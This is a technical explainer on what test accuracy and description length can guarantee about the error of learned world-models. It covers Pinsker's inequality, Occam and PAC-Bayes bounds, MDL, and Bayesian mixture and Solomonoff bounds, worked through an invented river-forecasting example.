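# Error bounds for predictions from learned world-models: what accuracy and complexity can guarantee

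## What does it mean to bound the error of a prediction taken from a learned model?

A learned world-model is a probability distribution over observations that a training procedure has fitted to data. People or programs then use it to answer questions about the world. Language models are examples, as are the video models that some robots use for planning. Bounding the error of an answer means proving that it lies within a stated distance of the right answer, without knowing the right answer. Such a proof needs premises, and two facts about a model are fairly easy to obtain: how well it has predicted data so far and how complex it is. The question is how much those two facts can guarantee about the error.

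*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "world-model" only for models that predict the consequences of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also includes models that predict the next observation from earlier ones alone, partly because recordings without actions, such as internet video, are much more plentiful. The wider sense suits error bounds better because the same mathematics covers both kinds of model. Here, a world-model Q is any learned distribution over observations, and P is the true distribution.

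A query is a question put to the model. For example, the model might answer "what is the chance that the river rises tomorrow?" with 0.2. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated worlds with many agents, has four types of query: how large a visible quantity will be, whether an event will occur, what a hidden trait or rule of the world is, and what would happen if someone changed the current state. A model can be good at one type and poor at another. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a world-model as a compression of past observations, and adds that one such model is better than another only if it preserves the distinctions needed to answer the intended queries.

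The numbers below mostly come from one made-up example. A water authority has 100,000 daily records from gauges along several rivers. Each record holds a week of rainfall and river levels, followed by the next day's level. The authority trains a model with 1,000 parameters on these records and then asks it about ordinary days, about floods, and about opening a dam. Ordinary days fill the records. Floods appear in about one record in a thousand, so about 100 times. Nobody opened the dam during the years in question. For now, suppose that the records are independent draws from P. (Real weather is nothing like that, since a wet Monday makes a wet Tuesday more likely.)

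### Measures of error and of complexity

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened, averaged over cases. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats. If the river model assigned a probability of 0.8 to a rise and the river rose, the loss for that day is 0.22 nats. The loss would be 1.61 nats if the probability had been 0.2, and 6.9 nats if it had been 0.001.

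Even a perfect model has some loss, because the world is partly random. The expected log loss of P itself is the entropy. A fair coin flip, a standard example used in *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022), has an entropy of 1 bit, so no forecaster can average a lower loss. The excess loss, ε, is the model's expected log loss minus the entropy. If the true chance of a rise tomorrow is 0.3 and the model gives 0.2, the model's expected loss is 0.639 nats, the entropy is 0.611 nats, and ε is 0.028 nats.

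Excess loss is also called KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). It is the expected logarithm of the ratio of true to model probability, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For the river it is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8), which is again 0.028. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives an example in which all of the loss is excess. In a sentence about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, a human reader is certain who "they" are, so the entropy is zero. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

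Most people who consult a river model want to know how far off a probability might be, rather than the error in nats. Total variation distance (TV) measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If there are only two possible outcomes, and one has a true probability of 0.3 and a model probability of 0.2, TV is 0.1. When the outcome is an exact water level, TV covers every event that can be described in terms of that level. A TV of 0.1 then means that, for any yes-or-no question about tomorrow's level, the model's probability of "yes" is within ten percentage points of the true probability.

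Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV ≤ √(ε/2), with ε in nats.

In the example the right-hand side is √(0.028/2), or 0.119, and the true distance is 0.1, so the bound is nearly exact. The bound is often much looser. If the true chance of a flood is 0.001 and the model gives 0.01, then ε is 0.0067 and Pinsker's inequality allows a gap of 0.058, more than six times the real gap of 0.009. This example also shows a limit of TV itself, which is tiny here even though the model overstates the risk tenfold.

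Because the bound scales with the square root of ε, tightening it tenfold requires a hundredfold reduction in excess loss. An ε of 0.02 guarantees a TV of at most 0.1, while guaranteeing 0.01 requires an ε of 0.0002. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and becomes vacuous, since TV never exceeds 1 for any model. A different inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, stays below 1 at every finite ε, but at 2 nats it gives 0.93, which is still too close to 1 to be of much use.

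A model's complexity can be measured by its description length, L, the number of bits needed to specify it in a code fixed before seeing the data. Picking one model from a list of a million takes about 20 bits. The river model, with its 1,000 parameters stored at 16 bits each, takes 16,000. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the condition that makes such lengths meaningful: the sum of 2^(-L) over all models must not exceed 1. So at most 2^k models can have a length of k bits or less. Because so few models can have short descriptions, a model that has one is unlikely to fit many records by luck, and the bounds from description length depend on this. The code must be fixed first because someone who had already seen the records could give a very short name to whichever model happened to fit them, and its length would then be worthless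 as evidence.

### Measured accuracy and the unknown floor

Pinsker's inequality requires a value for ε, but a test set only gives an estimate of expected log loss, which is the sum of the entropy and ε. Suppose the river model averages 0.62 nats per day on records kept out of training. If the entropy is 0.60, then ε is 0.02 and the model's probabilities are, on average, within 0.1 of the truth. If the entropy is 0.12, then ε is 0.5 and the inequality guarantees only that they are within 0.5 on average. Arora and Goyal make the same point about text, where nobody can compute the excess ε from the corpus alone.

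Comparisons between models do not have this problem, because the entropy of a fixed dataset is the same for every model and cancels, so a difference in loss is a difference in ε (apart from sampling error). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log loss of several of the company's models on a held-out dataset drawn from the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much later model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This finding does not depend on the entropy of the code. But OpenAI lists an "unknown floor" among the metric's drawbacks, because it does not know how much of the remaining 0.76 is randomness in the data.

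Comparison with the best model shows that GPT-3.5 has an excess loss of at least 0.23, but this is a lower bound on error, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. The only upper bound available without further information is the loss itself, since entropy cannot be negative. If the figures are in nats, an ε of at most 0.76 gives an average TV of at most 0.62 per token (a word or a piece of one). This bound is not vacuous, but it is so weak that few people would act on it.

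A tighter bound on ε requires a lower bound on the entropy, but a model's loss gives only an upper bound. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among many models, about 0.71 bits per byte of text, as a rough estimate of the entropy. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of giving a sense of scale. A guarantee cannot rely on it, because if the true entropy is lower, every model's ε is higher than the estimate implies.

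There is some reason to think that the entropy of text is lower. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss of four models as the amount of preceding text grew. On a large collection of web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. The paper also compared each model's loss with the uncertainty in its own predictions. For three of the four models, the two averages agreed closely at long contexts, as they would if the model matched P. The paper notes that this agreement could have other explanations. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has an average uncertainty of 0.611 nats and an average loss of 0.611 nats. If a barometer reading each morning is enough to determine whether it will rain, the entropy given that reading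 is zero and the forecaster's entire loss is excess.

Extrapolation is another way to estimate the entropy of language. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of language models of different sizes, consists of a constant, 1.61, plus two terms that shrink as the model and its training data grow. Arora and Goyal interpret the constant as the entropy of language and the other terms as excess loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, the excess is about 0.25 nats per token, which by Pinsker's inequality implies a distance of at most about 0.35. This is an informed estimate rather than a proven bound, because it assumes that an unlimited model with unlimited data would learn the distribution exactly, and because the constant depends on how the text is split into tokens. By contrast, the entropy is known for a simulator whose programmer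 set the odds.

### Four uses of one model

The simplest use of the model is to predict the next case. The authority uses it to predict tomorrow's level from the past week's data, where tomorrow is drawn from the same distribution as the records. Excess loss directly measures how well the model does this.

A second use is conditioning on an event, such as asking how likely the water is to reach the hospital given that the river floods tomorrow. The answer depends on a small part of Q, where the error may be far larger than the average. How much larger depends on how rare the event is.

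The authority can also forecast ten days ahead by treating the model's prediction of tomorrow's level as an observation, using it to predict the next day's level, and so on. This kind of forecast is called a rollout. From the second day on, the model's inputs include its own predictions, and an early error can put the model in situations unlike any in its records.

Finally, the authority can use the model to decide whether to open the dam, by comparing the predicted outcomes of opening it and keeping it shut. Here the query depends on the decision, and the authority will tend to choose the action with the better predicted outcome. Wang and colleagues warn that this kind of selection can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

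A model that performs well in one use may not perform well in another. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a test of three saved versions of a world-model on a task in which an agent plans its way to a goal. When the goals were distant, the version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst planner of the three. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the test covered only one task and three versions, which also differed in how much history they took in. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves by construction that a bound on prediction error does not guarantee that the model ranks the best action first. If one action succeeds with a true probability of 50% and another with 49%, a model that gives them 50% and 51% is never off by more than two points, but it ranks them in the wrong order. The same construction works for arbitrarily small errors. In this example,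 the wrong choice lowers the chance of success by only one point.

### Average error and the error of one answer

Excess loss is an average over the cases that P produces. Much of what follows depends on the difference between a bound on that average and a bound on the error of a single answer.

An error bound can hold on average without holding for every group of cases. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for a drug's effect on each patient. The ranges could contain the true effect for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, provided they are right often enough for older patients. A 22-year-old then couldn't rely on the 95% guarantee, even though it is true.

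The river model can fail in the same way. Suppose that its ε is 0.02. Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages, so the average TV over days is at most 0.1. But the excess may be spread unevenly. If all of it falls on one day in a hundred, the excess on those days is 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then only bounds TV by 1, which is always true. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative can exceed ten times its average in at most a tenth of cases, so on at least 90% of days the excess is at most 0.2 nats and TV is at most 0.32. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) takes the same step from an average guarantee to one that covers most individual cases. The step does not identify the bad days, so tomorrow's error may still be large.

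Barber and colleagues review proofs that, without assumptions about P, any method guaranteeing 95% coverage at every individual point must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every point that does not recur exactly. This is because finite data cannot rule out a sudden jump in P at the point in question. They then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An overall coverage of 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the errors fell within one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. Their main theorem is that no method does essentially better than this crude one. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) accepts the same limits and seeks guarantees of intermediate strength.

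These theorems concern prediction ranges, not log loss, but the difficulty is much the same for the river, because almost every exact combination of rainfall and levels is missing from the gauge records. If we assume that a little more rain never changes the distribution of levels by much, then records of similar days are evidence about this one. The authority has to take that assumption from hydrology, since neither the model's accuracy nor its length implies it.

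The dam is a harder case because the records contain no similar days. Yang and colleagues note that two predictors can fit the same training data and receive comparable guarantees, yet disagree elsewhere. One river model might work out the downstream level from the flow of water past the dam. Another might have learned only that the upstream and downstream gauges rise together. While the dam stays shut, the two could give the same probabilities on every record, with the same log loss and similar description lengths. If the dam opens and the upstream level drops, the first model predicts a rise downstream and the second predicts a fall.

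## How do training accuracy and description length bound error on new cases?

While the dam stays shut, tomorrow comes from the same distribution as the days in the records. The river model's accuracy on its training records and its description length together give a guarantee about its error on such days. Training accuracy alone cannot, because training selects the model for its score on those records. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives an extreme case in which a program predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The program may use any table that assigns an answer to each number. Given the birthdays of half the students, it can always find a table that fits them perfectly. It can only guess for the other half, so its error rate across all students is about 25% although its training error is zero.

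The generalization gap is the expected loss on new cases minus the average loss on the training cases. The simplest bound on this gap applies to a model that was not fitted to the training data.

### One model, chosen in advance

Suppose the water authority borrows a model from hydrologists abroad who have never seen its records. The loss on a record is 1 if the model gives the wrong answer to "will the river rise?" and 0 if it gives the right one. Because the model did not depend on the records, its losses on them are like tosses of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability equal to the model's true error rate.

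Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the average of such tosses can be. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives it as follows. Let g be the gap and n the number of records. For losses between 0 and 1, and for any positive t, the expectation of e^(tng) is at most e^(nt²/8). By Markov's inequality, the probability that g exceeds s is then at most e^(nt²/8 − nts). The choice t = 4s makes this as small as possible:

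P(g > s) ≤ e^(−2ns²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for s gives a gap of at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, that is 0.0039. If the borrowed model is wrong on 20% of the records, the bound on its true error rate is 20.4%. The remaining 5% is the chance of drawing unrepresentative records, which cannot be eliminated. As Seldin points out, a fair coin can land heads 1,000 times in a row, and someone who sees only those tosses will badly misjudge the coin.

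### Dividing δ among many models

Training compares many models and keeps one that did well. For each model, there may be up to a 5% chance that its training accuracy exceeds its accuracy on new cases by more than 0.0039. Among 1,000 models, an average of up to 50 could have a gap that large, and training will tend to pick one of those 50.

The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of M models is allowed a failure probability of δ/M, the probability that any of them breaks its bound is at most δ. The formula stays the same except that ln(M/δ) replaces ln(1/δ).

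The shares need not be equal. A model with a description of L bits can have the share δ × 2^(−L). If no description is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality implies that these shares add up to at most δ. The reason can be seen by tossing a fair coin repeatedly and writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The tosses begin with a particular description of L bits with probability 2^(−L). They cannot begin with two different descriptions, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. In some description languages, one description can be the beginning of another. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) corrects for this by adding 2 log₂ L + 1 bits, which is about 21 bits for a description of 1,000 bits. When every model's description has the same known length, as with 1,000 parameters at 16 bits each, no extra bits are needed.

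Putting each model's share into Hoeffding's inequality gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks, regardless of the training method. The code must be fixed in advance because the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own failure probability, and Seldin notes that this step fails if that probability depends on the records.

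The table gives the results for 100,000 records and δ = 0.05. The last column uses a sharper formula, derived below, for models with no training errors.

| Description length (bits) | Largest gap, any training error | Largest error rate, no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.7% |
| 16,000 (the river model) | 0.24 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 (vacuous) | vacuous |

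A model of 1,000 bits that is wrong on 10% of its training records is therefore wrong on at most 15.9% of new days. For the river model with the same training error, the bound is about 34%. At a million bits, the gap between the training error and the bound is 1.9, so the bound is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. The gap reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits of description per record, whatever the number of records.

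Yang and colleagues note that replacing a specialist's list of models with one a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the description length. For a 1,000-bit model, this raises the gap from 0.0590 to 0.0596. Halving the gap takes about four times as many records or a description a quarter as long.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) shows that a better proof would not, in general, make the gap much smaller. Langford starts from an exact version of the bound, which the square-root formula simplifies and slightly loosens. He then constructs a problem in which the models make their errors independently and each has a true error rate equal to the limit that the bound sets. In that problem, some model reaches or exceeds its limit with probability at least δ − δ², or 0.0475 when δ is 0.05, so the bound is almost as tight as possible without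 other information. If all the models on the list were known to be identical, for example, the formula for one model would apply and description length would not matter.

### Models with few training errors

The square root comes from the randomness of averages, and an average of rare events varies less. This helps most if the model makes no training errors at all. A model with a true error rate above q gets n independent records right with probability at most (1 − q)^n, which is less than e^(−qn). Setting this equal to the model's share of the failure probability gives

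error rate ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

For 1,000 bits and 100,000 records, the result is 0.7%, compared with 5.9% from the square-root formula. Yang and colleagues add that if some rule on the list is exactly right and takes k bits to describe, the shortest model that fits the records cannot be longer than that rule. That model's error rate is therefore at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, even if nobody knows which rule is right.

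This argument goes back to *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). Leslie Valiant had defined learning as finding, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right, or "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Blumer and colleagues proved that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the data is a learning method in Valiant's sense. The rule need not be the shortest, which matters because finding the shortest rule is often computationally hard. In the textbook account by Kearns and Vazirani, *Occam's Razor*, it is enough that the rule's length grows more slowly than the number of records, in proportion to that number raised to some power below 1. A lookup table does not qualify, because it stores every record and so its length grows in proportion to the number of records. The formula also gives no useful bound for a table, because it becomes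 vacuous at 1.44 bits per record and a table needs more than that to store the inputs along with the answers.

Real river models make errors on their training records, but a low training error rate still tightens the bound. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) proves a version that covers small, nonzero error rates. If a 1,000-bit model is wrong on 1% of its training records, this version limits its true error rate to 3.1%, while the square-root formula gives 6.9%.

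### Log loss

So far the loss has been between 0 and 1, but log loss has no upper limit. A model has infinite loss if it gives zero probability to something that then happens, and no finite set of records can rule out such a case in the future. McAllester caps the loss at a threshold. The bound then applies only to the capped loss, so it doesn't limit the actual loss in the worst cases. The alternative is to change the model so that it gives every outcome at least some minimum probability, which limits its actual log loss.

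Suppose that the river model's probability of a rise always lies between 0.001 and 0.999. Its log loss then cannot exceed 6.9 nats, and the gap in the Occam bound grows by a factor of 6.9. For a model of 1,000 bits, the gap is about 0.41 nats, which is large given that a forecast of 50% every day has a loss of only 0.69 nats. Raising the minimum probability to 0.01 reduces the gap to 0.27 nats, but the model must then give the same forecast for a chance of one in a thousand as for one in a hundred.

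Even a small gap in log loss does not determine how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, because we still don't know the entropy, just as with held-out data.

### Distributions over models: the PAC-Bayes bound

A model whose parameters are arbitrary real numbers has no finite description. Rounding each parameter to 16 bits gives it one, but often uses more bits than necessary, because many nearby settings predict about equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the rounding because they apply to a distribution over models, from which a program draws a model at random for each query.

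The weights over models before anyone sees the data are the prior, π, and the distribution that training produces is the posterior, ρ. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved guarantees of this kind for any prior over any set of models. The prior need not be true in any sense; a poor choice makes the bound looser but not wrong. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state a later form for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

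expected loss ≤ training loss + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where both losses are averages over models drawn from ρ.

The KL divergence here compares two distributions over models, not river levels, and measures how much training has narrowed the choice of model. Suppose the prior spreads its weight evenly over 2^1000 models. If training selects a single model, the divergence is 1,000 ln 2, or 693 nats, the same as the description-length term in the Occam bound. If 2^900 of the models predict well and the posterior is spread evenly over those, the divergence is only 69 nats, and the gap falls from 0.059 to 0.020. When the posterior is a single model, PAC-Bayes is slightly worse than the Occam bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) puts the difference, for sharper versions of both bounds, at ln(2√n)/n, which is less than 0.0001 for the river records.

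The proof replaces the union bound with an average. Hoeffding's argument limits the expectation of e^(λg) for each model, so it also limits the average of that quantity over the prior. An inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan then connects the prior to the posterior: λ times the average gap under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the prior average of e^(λg). Applying Markov's inequality to that prior average gives a bound due to Olivier Catoni, whose monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) develops the method at length:

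average gap ≤ λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

Catoni's bound requires choosing λ before seeing the data. The posterior that minimizes the bound gives each model a weight proportional to its prior weight times e^(−λ × training loss). With log loss and λ = n, this is Bayes' rule.

With real-valued parameters, the divergence depends on how precisely training has to set them. McAllester takes a prior in which each parameter follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a posterior with the same spread around the trained values. The divergence is then half the sum of the squares of the trained values. If that sum is 500 for the river model's 1,000 parameters, the divergence is 250 nats, compared with 11,090 nats for 16,000 bits, and the gap falls from 0.24 to 0.036. But this is useful only if the model still predicts well with random noise of standard deviation 1 added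 to every parameter. If the noise has to be a tenth as large, a formula in Alquier's tutorial gives a divergence of about 2,060 nats and a gap of 0.10.

Langford notes a drawback of the guarantee, which covers the random draws and not the one model that most people would use. For log loss, a program can solve this by averaging the models' probabilities, weighted by ρ. The log loss of the averaged forecast is never more than the weighted average of the models' log losses, so the bound also covers the averaged forecast.

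### Two-part codes and convergence to the true distribution

The Occam bound takes the trained model as given, but description length can also guide the choice of model. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, a principle now known as minimum description length (MDL). *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the two-part version as a message. Alice and Bob both have the inputs, here the past week's rainfall and levels, and Alice wants to send Bob the outcomes. She first sends a model, which takes L bits, and then the outcomes in a code based on that model's probabilities. The length of the second part equals the model's total log loss, measured in bits.

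Suppose Alice has 100,000 records of whether the river rose, which it did on 30% of days. Encoding them without a weather model takes about 88,100 bits. A 1,000-bit model with a loss of 0.55 nats per record reduces the total, including the model, to about 80,300 bits. A 16,000-bit model with a loss of 0.50 nats fits better, but its total is also about 88,100 bits, so MDL selects the shorter model. Beyond about 208,000 records, the longer model has the smaller total, because its better fit saves bits on every record while its description stays the same length.

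Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover asked in 1991 how close a model chosen in this way comes to the true distribution P. Their answer uses what they called the index of resolvability. In the form given by Zhang, in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, with the description counted twice, it is the smallest value, over all models Q on the list, of

KL(P‖Q) + 2L ln 2/n.

The first term is the excess loss of the model Q, and the second is its description length divided by the number of records. Counting the description length twice makes the choice of model more stable, and the theorem needs some extra weight of this kind. Barron and Cover showed that the index limits how slowly the chosen model approaches P. *Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families* (2023) gives a later, simpler form of the result, which it credits to several authors. In this form, the expected distance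 between the chosen model and P is at most the index. This distance is always at least the square of the total variation distance, but it is not KL divergence.

Suppose the list contains a 100-bit model with an excess loss of 0.05 nats and a 1,000-bit model with an excess loss of 0.001 nats. With 10,000 records, the index is 0.064 and comes from the short model. With 100,000 records, the index is 0.015 and comes from the long model, so the average TV is at most about 0.12. As records accumulate, the method can use longer and more accurate models, and the error goes to zero if the list contains models arbitrarily close to P.

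Unlike the Occam bound for log loss, this result limits the distance from the truth without requiring the entropy. But the index contains KL(P‖Q), so evaluating it requires knowing in advance how closely the models on the list can approximate P, which cannot be determined from the records. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* also points out that Barron and Cover assumed from the start that description length is the right measure of complexity. Their theorem shows that minimizing description length works well when P is close to something with a short description in the chosen code.

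Two-part codes are awkward for neural networks because they require deciding how many digits of each parameter to send. Yang, Shi and colleagues instead have Bob retrain the model as the outcomes arrive, so Alice never sends parameters. They measure complexity as the number of extra bits this method uses compared with coding all the outcomes with the final model.

### Held-out records

The authority can get a guarantee much more simply by setting aside 10,000 records, training on the other 90,000, and measuring the finished model's loss on the 10,000. Like the model borrowed from abroad, this model was chosen without using the records that test it. Hoeffding's inequality for one model therefore applies, and the gap is at most √(ln 20/20,000), or 0.012, whatever the model's description length.

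The Occam bound on all 100,000 records is as tight as the held-out bound only for models of up to 39 bits. That limit depends on δ and on the fraction of records the authority held out, here a tenth, but not on the total number of records. Hardly any model used for prediction is that short, so in practice the held-out test gives the better guarantee when there are enough records to hold some out. Langford describes his exact version of the test bound as essentially perfectly tight.

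Complexity matters again when somebody uses the test results to choose a model. If the authority tests 1,000 models on the same 10,000 records and keeps the best, the union bound applies again, but the gap rises only to 0.022. Seldin treats this kind of validation as ordinary learning from a short list, where choosing among M candidates adds a ln M term to the bound.

The gap is larger if each new model depends on the results of earlier tests. Suppose the authority revises its model 100 times by a fixed procedure, and each time learns only whether the latest version beat the previous best. There are at most 2^100 possible sequences of answers, so there are at most 2^100 possible final models, and the gap is 0.060. If the authority sees the exact number of errors each time, there are 10,001 possible answers per round and the gap rises to 0.21. In effect, the sequence of answers is a description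 of the final model. Langford describes a similar way of coding a model, by the choices the training algorithm made.

There may also be no records to spare for testing. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on the held-out examples would have reduced the true error rate from 50% to zero. In his example with few data, a rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If these are test days, an exact calculation with δ = 0.1, split evenly between the two ends of the range, puts the true error rate between 30% and 47%. If they are training days, and the rule had a prior weight of 0.1, the range is 26% to 51%. For such a simple rule, the wider range may be acceptable because it allows training on all 100 days.

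Bazinet and colleagues suggest a compromise for when inputs are plentiful but outcomes are scarce. They train a simple second model, bound its error, and then measure how often the large model disagrees with it on fresh inputs. Suppose the simple model is the 1,000-bit one with an error rate of at most 3.1%, and the two models disagree on 2% of 10,000 new days for which the downstream gauge was broken. The true rate of disagreement is then at most 3.2%, so the large model is wrong on at most 6.3% of days. This holds with probability at least 90%, since either bound could fail. The calculation doesn't use the large model's description length.

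### Independent cases from the same source

All of these guarantees rest on two assumptions about the data, and neither a short description nor a held-out test can replace them.

New cases must come from the same distribution as the records, or the average loss on the records does not estimate the loss on new cases. If engineers dredge the channel next spring, a model with a certified error rate of 1% could be wrong every day afterwards. Yang and colleagues prove that language models can fail in a similar way. When a model solves a problem in steps, the answer to one step can remain visible in the text and happen to match the final answer throughout the training data. A model that learns to copy that earlier answer can be perfectly accurate on new text from the same source and still fail when someone gives it that step alone.

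The records must also be independent of one another. Hoeffding's proof replaces the expectation of a product over records with the product of their expectations, which is valid for independent records but not in general. Langford calls independence the only assumption in his theory that nobody can verify, and for weather he considers it reasonable only for well-separated days. The authority's records come from consecutive days, and a single storm raises the level at many gauges at once. If the 100,000 records were 10,000 independent ones, each with nine near-copies, the bound on the gap for a 1,000-bit model would be 0.19 instead of 0.059. The right number for the river depends on how long the effects of one day's rain last.

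## What can be guaranteed when the data are a single history?

A river has only one history, and each day in it depends on the days before. If the authority keeps many models and averages their forecasts, it can get a guarantee that holds even if the records are dependent and their distribution changes. This guarantee limits the total error over the history, not the error rate on new cases.

Suppose each evening the authority uses everything recorded so far to forecast whether the river will rise the next day, and then learns whether it did. The true distribution P now covers whole histories, so it can include seasons, week-long storms and a slow change in the climate.

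### The mixture bound

The authority lists some candidate distributions over histories, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and gives each a prior weight. The weights add up to 1. The mixture Q gives every history x the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities:

Q(x) = w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + …

The mixture's forecast for tomorrow is a weighted average of the candidates' forecasts, and Bayes' rule updates the weights every day. If a candidate gave today's outcome twice the probability that the mixture gave it, the candidate's weight doubles.

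Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, derives the bound from one observation. If P is on the list with weight w, then Q(x) is at least wP(x) for every history, because the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. Taking logarithms gives

−ln Q(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w).

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of each day given the days before it, so −ln Q(x) is the mixture's total log loss. This total therefore never exceeds the total for P by more than ln(1/w), however long the history. Averaging over histories gives

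total expected excess loss ≤ ln(1/w).

With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, the limit is 6.9 nats in total, however long the history runs. Over 10,000 days (about 27 years), the average is at most 0.0007 nats a day, so by Pinsker's inequality the average TV is at most 0.019. The Occam bound could not give such a figure because the entropy was unknown. Here the entropy cancels, but only because we assumed that P is on the list.

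Without that assumption, the mixture's total loss on any history is still at most ln(1/w₁) more than that of Q₁, and the same holds for every other candidate with its own weight. This bound compares the mixture only with the candidates, so if they are all poor, the mixture may be poor too. Hutter also covers the case where a candidate with weight w is only close to P. If its KL divergence from P over the whole history is at most c, the limit becomes ln(1/w) + c. For a candidate with an excess loss of 0.01 nats a day, c is 100 nats over 10,000 days, and the mixture's average excess is at most 0.011 nats a day.

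If P is deterministic, the bound limits the number of wrong bets. Suppose the authority always bets on the outcome with the higher probability under the mixture. Whenever the bet is wrong, the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so its loss that day was at least ln 2. There can be at most log₂(1/w) such days, or nine for 1,000 equally weighted candidates. No deterministic way of betting can do better in general. If the candidates are the 1,024 possible patterns of rises and falls over ten days, one of them will make every bet wrong.

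### Giving the true process some weight

The bound is useless if the prior gives the true process zero weight, which can happen even when the prior seems to rule nothing out. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with ravens. If a naturalist spreads the prior evenly over all possible fractions of black ravens, from 0 to 1, then any single fraction has zero weight, including 1. Even after the naturalist sees a million ravens, all black, the posterior probability that all ravens are black is still zero.

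The forecasts are better than this suggests. The mixture gives n black ravens in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), so its total log loss is ln(n + 1), which grows without limit but slowly, reaching only 9.2 nats after 10,000 ravens. If the naturalist instead puts half of the prior weight on exactly 1, the total for an all-black run never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It is hard to decide which values deserve such weight, since "exactly half" and "none" also seem reasonable.

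In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving weight to every process that a computer program can describe. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a process. The universal prior gives that process a weight of 2^(-K), and Kraft's inequality ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. Putting this weight into the mixture bound gives Solomonoff's bound:

total expected excess loss ≤ K ln 2.

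Hutter considers the assumption behind it very weak, because all valid physical theories can be computed to any precision. But K depends on the programming language, and for a real river it could be enormous.

### A process of 1,000 bits

If the shortest program for the river takes 1,000 bits, the total excess is at most 693 nats. Always forecasting 50% has an excess of at most 0.693 nats a day, so for the first 1,000 days this bound is no better than the one for that forecast. Over 10,000 days, the average excess is at most 0.069 nats a day and the average TV is at most 0.19.

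Solomonoff's own theorem, proved in 1978, concerns squared errors. His *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* restates it for sequences with two possible outcomes. The theorem bounds the squared difference between the mixture's probability of a rise and the true probability, summed over all time. The expected sum is at most about half of K ln 2, which is 347 here. The same limit follows from Pinsker's inequality.

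A forecast that is off by 0.1 or more contributes at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 34,700. The table gives the limits for other sizes of error.

| Size of error in the probability | Largest expected number of forecasts with an error that size or larger | Years of daily forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,390 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 34,700 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 million | 9,500 |

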